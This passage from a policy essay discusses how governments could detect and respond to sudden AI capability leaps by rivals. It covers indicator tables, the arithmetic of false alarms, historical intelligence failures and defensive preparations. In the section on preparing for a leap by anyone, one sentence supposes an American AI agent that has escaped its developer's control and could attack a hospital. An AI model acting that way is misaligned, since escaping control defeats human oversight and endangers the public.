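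The committee is better suited to long-term planning than to warning. Its members have the authority to act, since the deputy secretary of defence co-chairs it and most of the military services send their second-in-command. But it need only meet every three months, so if it learned of a leap at its next meeting, it would be about six weeks late on average. By contrast, British and American testers published their cyber results on K3 within about a week.

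A House amendment proposed in June 2026 would create a Pentagon cell to continuously monitor China's progress towards AGI, according to the House Rules Committee text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had still not finished the annual defence bill by mid-November.

In October 2026 Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Trump wants it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton is therefore responsible both for assessing rivals and for keeping the US ahead of them. The US Air Force had a similar conflict of interest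 during the missile gap.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, CAISI. Neither can compel developers to do anything, but the British institute has closer links to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director. Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. Still, close links to intelligence agencies have not prevented mistakes, since Chinese and Japanese models caught up faster than the Five Eyes agencies expected.

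The European Union's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the European Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The office can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. The system covers American and Chinese models if their developers offer them in the EU. However, an alert concerns the danger of a particular model, not how fast a country is advancing.

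### Designing a warning scheme

A warning scheme should settle in advance which evidence matters and what officials will do about it. An American scheme for watching China could begin with these indicators:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index | At least 5 points above trend | After each major release |
| Independent cyber tests | A Chinese model matches the best American ones | Within a week of release |
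| Chips in China | A known source adds a quarter to the estimated stock | Monthly |
| Gaps between releases | A leading developer releases nothing for six months but keeps hiring and buying chips | Monthly |
| Researchers' movements | Several specialists in one field stop publishing or join the same employer | Every three months |

DeepSeek's R1 would have triggered the first indicator because it was almost six points above its trend. Kimi K3 would have triggered neither indicator, since it was two points above the Chinese trend and its cyber results were too weak. These thresholds were set with hindsight, so classifying both models correctly is little evidence that the scheme would work next time.

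The chip indicator tracks new supply because smuggling makes estimates of the total stock too uncertain for changes in them to mean much. Beijing could trigger the indicator by approving the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 performs about as many calculations per second as an H100, so these chips would add nearly a third to China's estimated end-2025 stock.

Each level of alarm then needs an agreed response:

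| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | One indicator | Analysts seek a second source or test the model within a week |
| Alert | Two indicators that rest on separate evidence | Named officials get a briefing within two days; power companies and hospitals speed up security fixes |
| Confirmed | Independent tests find a leap of at least 7 points or a dangerous new skill | Leaders consider emergency spending, trade controls and joint action with allies |

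Emergency measures should expire after, say, 90 days unless leaders renew them. Otherwise a mistaken alarm could leave behind years of restrictions.

Beijing could use a similar scheme but would need different indicators, above all of what American companies do with their unreleased models.

### Living with false alarms

Suppose a government reviews an indicator every three months and 5% of these periods contain a real leap. The indicator catches 90% of the leaps but also gives an alarm in 10% of the other periods. Over 1,000 periods:

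| | Real leap | No leap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

About two in three alarms would be false, even though the indicator is right about 90% of the time. The government would get an alarm roughly every 21 months. When there was no alarm, the chance of a missed leap would be only 0.6%.

A 5% chance every three months amounts to almost 19% a year, which may be too high. If the chance were 5% a year, about nine alarms in ten would be false.

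If a second indicator were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of a real leap would rise from 32% after one alarm to 81% after both. But a government that waited for both would miss 19% of leaps instead of 10%. A second indicator that relied on the same evidence as the first would add nothing.

Leaders don't need to be sure before they do something cheap. A response is worth its cost if

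cost < chance that the leap is real × harm the response would prevent

Suppose a response would prevent 50 units of harm if the alarm is correct. Its expected benefit is up to 16 units after one alarm and up to about 40 after two independent alarms. A security update that imposes a burden of 5 units should therefore start after the first alarm, while an emergency programme that imposes 30 should wait for the second, unless the delay would make it useless. Since most early alarms are false, the first responses should also be easy to reverse.

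False alarms also damage the credibility of whoever raises them. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely than it later did in October, but none came that May. Betts reports that David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility over that false alarm and couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

The same could easily happen to a new warning office. With the indicator above, there is a 31% chance that the office's first three alarms will all be false, even if everyone does their job perfectly. Leaders should know this before the first alarm, and every alarm should come with a probability.

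The office's record can mislead people in other ways. If power companies fix their systems after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may look like a mistake. Someone who never warns can also be right nearly every year. Betts repeats a story about a retired British official who had dismissed predictions of war from 1903 to 1950 and boasted that he was wrong only twice. He was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

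Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the results of a warning lie on a spectrum between success and failure. A government could keep separate records of whether a warning was accurate, whether it arrived in time and whether anyone acted on it. These records would show whether the government needed better analysts, faster briefings or more attentive leaders.

### Which reforms have worked

Langan Riekhof and Lin propose several reforms, and the evidence for them comes mostly from history. Betts is sceptical of organisational reforms in general. He argues that they tend to weaken with time and often create new problems while solving old ones.

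The best-supported proposal is to have scientists work under a rival's constraints. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would work. The experiment showed what a small country's scientists could do, but not whether any government would try to build a bomb.

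A similar AI team, limited to the chips available to a Chinese company, might have discovered before R1 how far improved software could compensate for weaker hardware. But such a team would be expensive for CAISSI, since even DeepSeek's disputed figure of $5.6 million for one training run is more than half the centre's regular annual budget.

The second proposal is a standing dissenter, who would get decision makers to consider and prepare for unlikely events. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel have had units that argue against the prevailing view, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 still surprised Israel. Langan Riekhof and Lin want the dissenter to challenge policymakers as well as analysts, which at least addresses the problem Betts identified.

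Dissenters can also make estimates worse. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet forces. Many members of Team B already thought the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union, and several of their main conclusions proved too alarming. A government could reduce this danger by rotating the role of dissenter and recording each person's forecasts.

Rehearsed response plans are easier to justify, because an exercise can reveal confusion before it does harm. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend preparing now for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and agreeing in advance how to inform the public in a crisis. But exercises don't fix the problems they reveal. In 2019 American officials rehearsed a flu pandemic and found that agencies were unsure who was in charge, and there was similar confusion when COVID-19 arrived the next year. Every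 exercise should therefore end with a list of fixes, each with a deadline and someone responsible for it.

After the September 11 attacks and the search for weapons in Iraq, American intelligence used reviews to change its training and methods. Langan Riekhof and Lin want reviews to also ask why leaders ignored warnings and made no plans. They argue that looking only for failures of warning lets policymakers escape responsibility.

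Reviews don't always find the right remedy. After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed several changes that resembled institutions the United States already had, although American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. If officials are punished only for missed warnings, they are encouraged to react to every alarm. Reviews should therefore examine false alarms too, including any expensive responses to them.

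### Preparing for a leap by anyone

Some preparations are useful whichever country leaps first, and even if the warning of a leap turns out to be false. Better cyber defence, for example, would protect a hospital from a Chinese attack, a criminal with an open-weight model or an American AI agent that had escaped its developer's control.

| Preparation | If a rival leaps | If nobody leaps | Effect on the race |
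|---|---|---|---|
| Faster security fixes and tested backups | Limits the damage from cyberattacks | Protects against criminals | Little |
| More testers with their own computing power | Shows quickly what the rival can do | Improves routine estimates | Little |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Makes it harder for the rival to gain even more | Removes one cause of sudden leaps | Preserves the leader's advantage |
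| A crash programme to build stronger AI | May narrow the gap, but slowly | Wastes money and alarms the rival | Speeds it up |
| Shorter safety testing | Saves a few weeks | Makes accidents likelier | Speeds it up |

Protecting models can make a programme harder to observe, but it also makes a rival less likely to leap forward by stealing them. The law that created the Pentagon committee also required the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare.

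Good defences could also make the race less dangerous by making a rival's success less frightening. If this halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.3 ahead could double its safety, which would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. Defences also make preventive action less tempting, because when the loss a government fears is halved, that loss must be twice as probable before it attacks.

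Cyber defence carries some risk, since a model that finds software flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit. A rival may be unable to tell which the government intends. Sharing repairs promptly with the makers of the affected software would somewhat reassure the rival, because a repaired flaw is of little use for an attack.

Expanding testing capacity would be among the cheapest preparations. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that the US testing centre has neither a basis in law nor proper funding. According to Transformer, a bill before the House would give the centre a legal basis but raise its funding to only $20 million, about a quarter of what Britain spends.
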